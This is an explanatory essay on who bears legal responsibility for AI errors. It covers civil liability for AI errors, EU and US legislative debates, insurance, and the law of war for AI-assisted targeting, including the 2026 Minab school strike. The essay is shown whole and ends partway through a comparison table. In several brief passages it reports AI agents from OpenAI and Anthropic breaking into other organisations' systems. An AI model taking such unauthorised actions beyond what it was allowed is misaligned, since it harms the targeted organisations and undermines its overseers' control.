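In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents, of preventing them and of running the legal system. One way is to charge the loss to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented that kind of accident at the lowest cost. The court doesn't have to establish who caused the particular accident, which makes the idea attractive when the cause of an AI error can't be determined.

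A developer with many customers can be the cheapest avoider even when its precaution costs more than any one customer's. The hospital's dose alarm costs $200,000 a year. If the supplier could build an equally good check into its software for $2 million a year, and 100 hospitals used the software, the check would cost $20,000 per hospital, a tenth of the price of a separate alarm. A rule that made the supplier pay for overdoses would encourage it to build the check.

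The argument is harder to apply when both the developer and the user must take care. If the supplier pays for every overdose, the hospital can save money by giving pharmacists less time to review orders. If the hospital pays for them all, the supplier has less reason to improve a model that only it can retrain.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) analyses this problem with an economic model. A user considers an action that brings a benefit but may injure someone else, and an AI system advises for or against it. The advice is always right when the system is reliable and right half the time when it hallucinates. The user can pay to check the output, which exposes some hallucinations but doesn't reveal the correct answer. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but buyers can't observe whether it has.

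If the user is liable, they make the best use of the system as it stands, checking its advice exactly when a check is worth the effort. But the developer invests nothing in improving the system, because buyers won't pay extra for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the user may follow the advice unchecked because the developer will pay for the harm.

The best rule therefore depends on how good the technology already is. The table uses values that De Chiara and colleagues use for a graph. The action gives the user a benefit of 4, but in 30% of cases it also causes harm of 20 to others and a reputational loss of 4 to the user. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The combined benefit is what the user and developer together gain after paying for checks, improvements and harm.

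| How often the advice is right at first | If the user is liable | If the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | The user checks. Combined benefit **1.12** | The user doesn't check, and the developer raises accuracy to 82%. Combined benefit **0.99** |
| 90% | The user checks. Combined benefit **2.04** | The user doesn't check, and the developer raises accuracy to 95%. Combined benefit **2.19** |

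With these figures, developer liability becomes a better rule than user liability once the advice is right about 83% of the time before human checks. That threshold applies only to this example, but in general, liability should move to the developer once human checks add little.

One compromise is to make the user liable unless they checked the output, and the developer liable if they did. De Chiara and colleagues find that this leads to too much checking, because users check partly to pass on the liability. Courts would also need proof that the user checked, and might accept a pharmacist's two-second approval as a check. Once the system is good enough that users stop checking, the developer escapes liability and stops investing. Splitting the loss gives each side only part of the incentive it would have if it bore the whole loss.

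If buyers could see how accurate a system was, user liability alone would give both users and developers the right incentives, because a more accurate system would sell for more. Published independent tests could therefore replace some of the incentive that developer liability provides.

The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that whoever is liable can pay and that a court can tell when bad advice led to the harm, which the court can't do in the infusion case. Bertolini doubts a more basic premise, that liability makes products much safer. He finds no evidence that European product liability law increased investment in safety, and credits safety regulation and companies' reputations instead. If he is right, lawmakers should choose the rule that compensates victims most cheaply, and it matters less who could have prevented the accident.

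### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2020, before the Commission proposed weaker rules, the European Parliament called for operators of high-risk AI systems to be strictly liable and to carry insurance. According to Bertolini, Parliament's text capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or serious non-material harm that led to financial loss. Bertolini supports the principle but not the caps, which could be far too low for a driverless-car crash with several victims. He also objects that several firms could count as operators of the same system.

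The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 kept negligence as the basis for most claims. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the proposal, explains that the directive would have created a rebuttable "presumption of causality" and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The presumption would have linked a defendant's fault to what the AI system did, but the victim would still have had to prove that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. Because the chance of this was 45% for the infusion patient, the presumption would have helped her little, though disclosure might have helped if the logs had survived.

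In May 2025, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission had already announced that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October. In December, the Legal Affairs Committee declined to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

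Both sides claimed to be preventing a patchwork of national rules. According to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules. *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, replied that businesses need legal certainty and were getting "legal roulette" instead. Virkkunen had a point, because the presumption would have operated within each country's own negligence law. Bertolini agrees with that criticism and considers the unamended directive even worse than none. But he expects fragmentation without it too and, unlike Virkkunen, concludes that the EU should adopt a single strict rule.

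Parliament took up the argument again on 22 October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on "a big reluctance by the Council", where national governments sit. He also said that the AI Act and the new product liability directive already covered some aspects of liability.

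Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. Kim van Sparrentak, of the Greens, said that if a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). She wants a law that also covers harm during testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and accused the other side of living on "a completely different planet".

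Not all the parties agree on this. Axel Voss, a German conservative who led Parliament's work on the directive, had warned of a "Wild West", according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. In the October debate, he proposed international inspections with liability requirements.

Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, gives the best answer to Kokalari. In an interview that Soares cites, he says fines under the Act can punish a violation without compensating the victim. A breach of the Act may help prove fault, but the infusion patient would still have to show that the AI system caused the overdose.

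### American policy and bills in Congress

In the United States, the Trump administration also prefers existing law, but presents liability as a way to make AI safe. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force warned companies to report incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", but didn't specify what would happen to companies that failed to.

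This policy works only if victims can win lawsuits. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak, and that there are few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the user should pay. A developer that expects most accidents to end like the infusion case, with no provable cause, has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

Several proposals in Congress would change that in part:

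- Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat. It would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents.
- The CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would lower the barriers to lawsuits by third parties against the companies that develop AI, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
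- A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, explains. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps.

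The hacking bill covers a kind of harm that computer records may well link to the agent responsible. A duty of care clarifies what counts as fault, so by itself it would not help a patient who can't prove the cause. Overriding state law could even leave some victims worse off if it removed claims they already have.

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report that they are preparing bills on company liability and on independent testing of advanced systems. Under De Chiara and colleagues' model, such testing would help users only if the results were public.

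Hilbert thinks lawsuits are too slow to be the only remedy, since a case can take years while a product reaches millions of people every week. He also proposes a specialised regulator, modelled partly on the Food and Drug Administration, that could require approval before the riskiest systems go on sale. Existing government testing institutes can evaluate a model but can't order a recall.

Developers usually object to liability they can't predict or control. Meta opposed a California safety bill in 2024 partly because it could make companies that release open models liable for what others do with them. Other developers have accepted some liability when the terms were clear. Microsoft promised in 2023 to defend paying customers against copyright claims over its AI systems' output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract users and commit the company to preventing infringement.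 After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance can turn an unpredictable liability into a regular cost. Bertolini proposes that the operator insure against the whole risk and pass the premium on in its prices. He objects to making several operators jointly liable when the cause is unknown, because each would buy cover for every accident, including those it could not have caused. Three policies would not triple the expected compensation, since the patient is paid only once. But each insurer would have its own overheads and lawyers, and the insurers would dispute the cause just as the companies they insure would.

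A rule that relies on insurance also needs insurers who are willing to sell the cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies, which applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. Other insurers do cover AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

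The wording of an exclusion matters most when the cause is unknown. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. If the hospital's policy excluded only losses that an AI system caused, the insurer would probably have to pay, because it could show only a 45% chance that the system caused the loss. If the policy excluded any claim connected with the use of AI, the insurer might refuse to pay even if the pharmacy had mixed the drug at the wrong strength.

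## Responsibility for military strikes planned with AI

Liability rules and insurance help only people who can bring a claim, and victims of a military strike rarely can. The law of war (international humanitarian law) requires an attacker to make certain checks before a strike but leaves most enforcement to the attacker's own government.

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) describes how the US military has added language models, including Claude and Grok, to Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform it uses for targeting. The system is an AI pipeline much like the infusion software. Analysts supply database entries, models read images and suggest targets, and a commander approves the strike.

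### What an attacker must check

The main rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), which lawyers call Additional Protocol I.

| Question | Rule | What an AI system might contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target military? | Article 52: it must contribute effectively to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage at the time | A label for a building or vehicle |
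| What has the attacker done to verify that? | Article 57: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible | A comparison of the database with recent images |
| Is the expected civilian harm excessive? | Articles 51 and 57: the attacker must weigh it against the concrete and direct military advantage | An estimate of how many people are nearby |
| Has anything changed? | Article 57: the attacker must cancel or suspend if the target turns out not to be military, or the harm would be excessive | An alert that civilians have arrived |

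Article 51 also bans attacks directed at civilians and attacks that don't distinguish them from military targets. If an attacker is in doubt about a building that civilians normally use, such as a school or a house, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) divides Article 57 into seven duties, beginning with the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Others include choosing weapons that reduce civilian harm and giving a warning when circumstances permit.

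These duties extend only to what is "feasible", a limit Queguiner discusses in a review of the article. Britain and several other countries define "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Planners may have a few minutes to check a missile launcher that is about to move, but they usually have time to get a new image of a building that has stood in the same place for years.

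AI can reduce the time available to review each target by producing targets faster than people can examine them. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets in 96 hours during recent operations, or one every 69 seconds. If each check took an analyst half an hour, about 26 analysts on duty at all times could have kept up. At 1,000 targets an hour, which Woodcock and Dorsey describe as a future ambition, the military would need 500 analysts on duty.

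Woodcock and Dorsey worry that this pace will become the baseline for judging which precautions were feasible. For a fixed building, that would be a mistake, because the attacker chose the pace and could have hired more analysts. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recounts that the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and later eliminated the positions. Experts had studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of the ones that harmed civilians in Afghanistan. A government that dismisses its checkers has a weak argument that checking was not feasible.

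The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it. Customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding, still applies to all three. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that the rules on conducting hostilities exist in both the Protocol and customary law. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* matches Articles 57 and 58 of the Protocol to the ICRC's list of customary rules.

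The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions but disputes some of its details. Its Law of War Manual long rejected the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. In July 2023, the Pentagon revised the manual to require commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

### The reasonable commander

Courts judge an attacker on the information available at the time, a principle known as the Rendulic rule. In 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his retreating troops to destroy homes and other property in northern Norway because he expected Soviet forces to pursue them. The Soviet forces did not, but in 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have concluded from what he knew that the destruction was necessary. It convicted him of other crimes.

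Later courts added that the commander must use the information reasonably. In *Galić* (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. A commander therefore can't plead ignorance of something a simple check would have revealed.

Suppose an AI system recommends bombing a building that is now a clinic:

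| | Stale database entry | Misidentified image | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Nobody updated the entry after an army unit moved out | A vision model labelled ambulances as missile launchers | The file correctly said "clinic", but a language model recommended a strike because a militia leader had once been a patient |
| Kind of error | Human input | Perception | Reasoning |
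| What a careful commander would check | The date of the entry and a recent image | The image itself and another source | The recommendation against the facts in the file |
| When the mistake might be reasonable | Recent images showed no sign of the change | The image would also have misled a trained analyst, and no other source was available in time | Rarely, because the correct facts were available |

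Planners can easily check the date of a database entry. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo notes that targeting platforms let planners choose their datasets, flag old data and prompt for newer images. Bo argues that failing to configure these functions properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. This argument is persuasive for a military planner who chooses the settings for an operation, but it applies less clearly to a contractor who sets the defaults months earlier, because Article 57 places the duty to verify on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack.

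A commander who relies on a model to identify targets in images needs to know how often it is wrong. Suppose it correctly labels 95% of launchers and 95% of civilian vehicles, and 1 vehicle in 20 is a launcher. Of 2,000 vehicles, it would flag 95 of the 100 launchers and 95 of the 1,900 civilian vehicles. A flagged vehicle would be a launcher only half the time, so a commander who attacked because the model was "95% accurate" would not be acting reasonably. If a second source with the same accuracy and independent errors also identified the vehicle as a launcher, the probability would rise to 95%. Agreement between two models that relied on the same outdated database would not provide the same assurance, because they could share the same errors.

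A wrong recommendation is harder to excuse, because the commander has to make the legal judgment. Some lawyers argue that the law of war doesn't require a human to select each target. Even then, a person decides to launch the attack and must take the precautions the law requires.

### Responsibility of states and individuals

Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and a victim's government doesn't have to identify the soldier at fault. This matters when different people hold different pieces of the relevant knowledge. An analyst may know that the database is out of date, while the commander sees only a target marked "verified". It may be that neither has committed a crime, but the state has still failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

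However, a state is responsible only if it has broken a rule, which Crootof points out leaves a gap for genuine accidents. Enforcement is also weak. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012, it held that Italy's courts had to give Germany immunity from claims over the German army's crimes in the Second World War.

Criminal guilt requires proof of what a particular person did and knew. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be guilty of subordinates' crimes. The statute of the International Criminal Court applies this to military commanders who knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits AI errors poorly because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a model can't commit one. If a commander approves a model's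 bad recommendation and nobody else has committed a crime, prosecutors have to base their case on the commander's own conduct and state of mind.

### Mistakes and recklessness

Under Article 32 of the ICC's statute, a mistake of fact is a defence to a war crime if it means that the person lacked the required state of mind. An officer who honestly believes that a clinic is a barracks doesn't intend to attack a clinic. The belief need not be reasonable, but judges are less likely to accept that an absurd belief was honest.

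Courts disagree about whether an officer is criminally liable for attacking despite suspecting that the target is civilian. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the judges in *Galić* held that this word covers recklessness but not negligence. The ICC's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have mostly read that requirement as excluding recklessness.

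| What the officer knew about the clinic | War crime under *Galić*? | War crime under the usual ICC reading? | Did the state breach its duty to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it was a clinic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saw a serious chance that it was and accepted the risk | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if a further check was feasible |
| Didn't realise, but a feasible check would have shown it | No | No | Yes |
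| Made every feasible check and was still wrong | No | No | No |

AI could make reckless attacks more common. If a system's screen shows a 70% probability that a building is military and an officer attacks without further checks, there is a written record that the officer was shown the risk. Whether the attack is a war crime could depend on which court hears the case. A system that shows only a green tick would hide the same risk and make recklessness harder to prove.

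Bo argues that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. That inference is sound when the failure suggests that the officer preferred not to know, but weaker when the officer trusted a system that everyone else trusted, because even a very careless person may be unaware of the risk. Crootof thinks the high bar for war crimes is appropriate and would address accidents in other ways.

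National military law can punish some careless conduct that is not a war crime. An American officer who neglects a required check can be charged with dereliction of duty, for which negligence is enough.

### Why civil claims rarely succeed in American courts

In the United States, an injured civilian can't sue the federal government unless it consents, a principle called sovereign immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives consent for many negligence claims, but it has exceptions that cover most airstrikes:

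- **Injuries abroad.** In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the act excludes all claims for injuries suffered in a foreign country, even if the careless decision took place in the United States. An analyst in Virginia who neglects a database therefore creates no claim for a family in another country.
- **Combat.** The act excludes claims arising from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war.
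- **Policy judgments.** The act also excludes decisions that involve discretion, which could cover the choice of a targeting system.

Suing the officer personally doesn't avoid these exceptions, because federal law generally makes the government the defendant instead. Courts may also refuse to review the decision. American missiles destroyed a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory in 1998, and in 2010 a federal appeals court declined to hear the owners' claims because judging the attack was a political question.

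The combat exception can protect suppliers too. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger plane, killing 290 people. According to Crootof, the ship's Aegis combat system had marked the plane with a fighter jet icon, and the crew fired despite contrary data. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), victims' families sued the government and companies involved in making Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims, reasoning that the military owes no duty of reasonable care in tort to people against whom it directs force in war. The families therefore never got a trial on whether the display was badly designed. In 1996, the United States settled a case that Iran had brought before the International Court of Justice, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families.

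Suppliers also have the government contractor defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine who drowned in a helicopter crash argued that the escape hatch was badly designed. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about but the government didn't.

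This defence fits a general-purpose language model less well than it fits a hatch. The government may never have approved precise specifications for a model that a company first trained for commercial customers, and nobody specified how it would respond to each image or file. But the protection in *Koohi* doesn't depend on specifications, so a foreign civilian who sued would probably still lose. A supplier that ignored the military's instructions would have a weaker claim to that protection.

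Crootof argues that military contractors have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their products can do, though *Boyle*'s requirement to warn gives them a reason to be candid. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. That warning could help Anthropic in a later lawsuit, but it hurt the company in the short term, since the Pentagon labelled its defence model a supply chain risk.

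### The strikes on Belgrade and Kunduz

Two strikes without modern AI show what usually happens after bad information leads to an attack. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away. An officer had estimated the agency's position from street addresses on maps that did not show the embassy's new site. The military's databases still placed the embassy at its old address, so checking them did not reveal the error. An intelligence officer who doubted the location did not manage to stop the strike.

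On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The intended target was a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. The crew had left in a hurry without the list of protected sites. When their equipment directed them to an open field, they chose a large building nearby that seemed to match a verbal description of the target. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to the US military days earlier. About a minute before firing, the crew sent those coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that they matched a protected site.

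| | Belgrade, 1999 | Kunduz, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3 | At least 42 |
| Did the military have the right location? | No, its databases had the old address | Yes, on its list of protected sites |
| Discipline | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six | The military disciplined 16 people |
| Criminal charges | None | None |
| Payments to victims | $4.5 million for the dead and injured | $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury |
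| Payment for the building | $28 million to China | $5.7 million set aside for rebuilding |

China never accepted that the 1999 bombing of its embassy in Belgrade was a mistake, but a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal recommended no investigation into it. The committee reasoned that the aircrew had received the wrong target and that senior leaders had relied on wrong information from another agency. A commander who received a wrong target from an AI system could make the same argument, unless there was reason to doubt the target.

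That argument is much weaker for Kunduz, because the correct information was available before the crew fired. The American military's investigation found that some of those involved had violated the law of war. General Joseph Votel, the military's commander for the region, nevertheless said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. MSF asked for an independent international inquiry, but neither the American nor the Afghan government agreed to one.

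The outcomes depended more on who the victims were than on how careless the attackers were. At $6,000 each, the 42 deaths in Kunduz come to $252,000, a small fraction of what the United States paid for three deaths and more than 20 injuries in Belgrade. China could press its claim because it was a major power, while the Kunduz families had to accept what the military offered.

Software could easily have prevented the error at headquarters in Kunduz by comparing the coordinates with the no-strike list. The same check would have failed in Belgrade because the list was wrong. Militaries that use AI for targeting will therefore find it harder to excuse an error like the one in Kunduz, but they can still make errors like the one in Belgrade, and can make them much faster.

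### Whether autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible

In both strikes, people chose the target. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a weapon that chooses its own targets would leave nobody who could fairly be held responsible for its mistakes. The programmer may have warned that it would sometimes attack the wrong target, and can't control what it does once it has learned from experience. The commander sends it into battle but doesn't determine whom it attacks. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so using such weapons would be unethical.

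The usual reply is that duties attach to the people who deploy and use a weapon, whatever it then does. A commander decides where to release it, for how long and against what, and must take feasible precautions in those choices. If nobody can predict whether the weapon will distinguish a clinic from a barracks, using it near clinics may be an indiscriminate attack. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility also extends up the chain of command to the military and civilian leaders who decide how their forces may use these weapons.

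This reply works well when someone was careless in building, testing or using the weapon. It doesn't answer Sparrow when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still killed civilians. Defenders can say that conventional weapons also kill people when nobody is to blame, such as when a well-maintained missile veers off course. But Sparrow's concern is that an autonomous weapon replaces a decision that a soldier could have been held responsible for. The more such decisions a military hands to machines, the more deaths there could be for which nobody is responsible, much as Matthias feared for civilian machines.

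Most current targeting systems still require a person's approval, so Sparrow's argument doesn't apply to them directly. But Woodcock and Dorsey argue that operators increasingly approve a system's output without examining the intelligence behind it. Blaming only the operator would then be unfair for a different reason, because other people decided how little time the operator would have.

Victims could be compensated before anyone settles who was responsible. In a 2016 article, *War Torts*, Crootof proposed making states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no one has committed a war crime, and she still argues for a way to compensate victims of accidents. Such a scheme would resemble strict liability, with the state as operator. The difficulty is political, because the states that would pay the most would first have to agree to it.

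### American policy and the UN talks

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter first issued in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2012 text, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, listed human error, human-machine interaction failures, and software coding errors as separate causes of unintended attacks. The updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also required senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the updated directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability.

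NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises it as keeping commanders at every level personally accountable for their obligations. That gives superiors a basis for discipline but doesn't change what prosecutors must prove. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy.

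Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later that he was concerned about any revision that would shorten testing or limit the judgment of commanders and operators. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published an article calling for tighter definitions rather than an overhaul. The 90 days ended on 3 September.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, not just drones and missiles. Even then, a system that recommends a target and waits for approval would not count as an autonomous weapon, although its errors can kill just as many people.

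A Senate panel approved rules on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Vincent reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that the Pentagon set deadlines for the new command two months after Hegseth proposed it.

International rules are further off. At UN talks in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, states pledged to develop rules within two years but did not decide whether they would be binding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries support binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel are among the opponents. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Any of the convention's 128 parties can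 block a treaty, and some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating elsewhere.

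## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and its building had once been part of the base. Because the US military had used Maven to plan the campaign, people soon began arguing over how much of the mistake to attribute to AI.

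Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave a total of 168, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Iranian officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that at least 175 had died. Egypt Independent attributes the highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, to Iranian state media. The figure of 168 children may be a misreading of the earlier total of 168 dead. The two lowest counts are better documented, because the prosecutor listed the victims by role and the mission made its own inquiries.

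The United States almost certainly carried out the strike. Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States used in this war. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said in May that the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports the UN mission's finding that two missiles hit the school a short time apart. The first hit the lower floor, and the second hit upstairs after children had gone there.

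The mission also found that the school building was "the intended point of impact". That rules out a stray missile but doesn't show what the planners believed the building was.

### From the database to the launch

The table treats a link in the chain as established if public images, an official inquiry or a named official supports it. Most links inside the military rest on unnamed sources.

| Link | What happened | Status |
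|---|---|---|
| Building | A wall had separated the school from the base for about ten years | Established |
| Database entry | The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building as military | Unnamed sources |
| Analyst's note | In 2019, an analyst recorded changes at the site in a tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed sources |
| Imagery review | Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry | Unnamed sources |
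| Extra vetting | Central Command could have requested a further check of the intelligence | Unknown whether it did |
| Maven in the campaign | The military used it to plan strikes | Established |
| Maven and the school | Maven recommended the site for the first day | Unnamed sources |
| Claude and the school | Claude worked within Maven | Unknown whether it processed the school's file |
| Civilian-harm review | Specialists did not assess the site | Unnamed sources |
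| Approval | A commander normally has to approve each target | Unknown who did |
| Impact | Tomahawks hit the building they were aimed at | Established |

Satellite images show that the building had its own wall and separate entrances by 2016 and a play area by 2017. Someone later painted its walls pink and blue. The school was also easy to find online. A Reuters investigation, reprinted by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found years of material about it.

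The DIA's database holds thousands of possible targets, each with an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A source told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026). Another source said the list identified the building as a factory. People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times that Central Command officers had used outdated DIA data to create the target coordinates. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* also cites an unnamed person for this account, so the two reports may not be independent.

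The Los Angeles Times reported the 2019 note, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises that report. The main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out deficiencies. It is unclear how plainly the analyst wrote that the building was a school. A note that mentioned only new walls would have been much easier to overlook.

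Maven's general role is publicly known. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley said Maven combined radar, satellite, drone and communications data, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and proposed how to carry out the strike. The Post's sources add that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied coordinates.

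Accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Decoder says Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither says what Claude did with this building. If Claude received only the DIA's label, then calling the school a military site would have followed logically from a wrong human input.

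A three-star commander usually approves targets after military lawyers review them. Cooper said in March that humans always make the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made it in this case too, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not said who approved the school as a target or what information that person saw.

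### Humans, AI or both

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that analysts had failed to notice changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. According to the article, the base was a "deliberate target", which planners select in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that software might have prevented the mistake, because even a simple internet search would have found the school.

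In September, Bloomberg published a different account, which EconoTimes summarises. People involved in the military's internal review said that records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility and that Maven recommended it for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg linked the absence of a civilian-harm review to staff cuts and to decisions that changed the team's role. Officials called the sequence a "cascade of preventable failures".

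A third view is that AI amplified an existing error. On the blog AI Realist, msukhareva argues that people could not have prepared and carried out hundreds of simultaneous strikes without algorithms, and that outdated records become more dangerous at that scale.

| | Semafor, March | Bloomberg, September | AI amplified the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the error began | Analysts missed the changes | Military records were out of date | The database was out of date |
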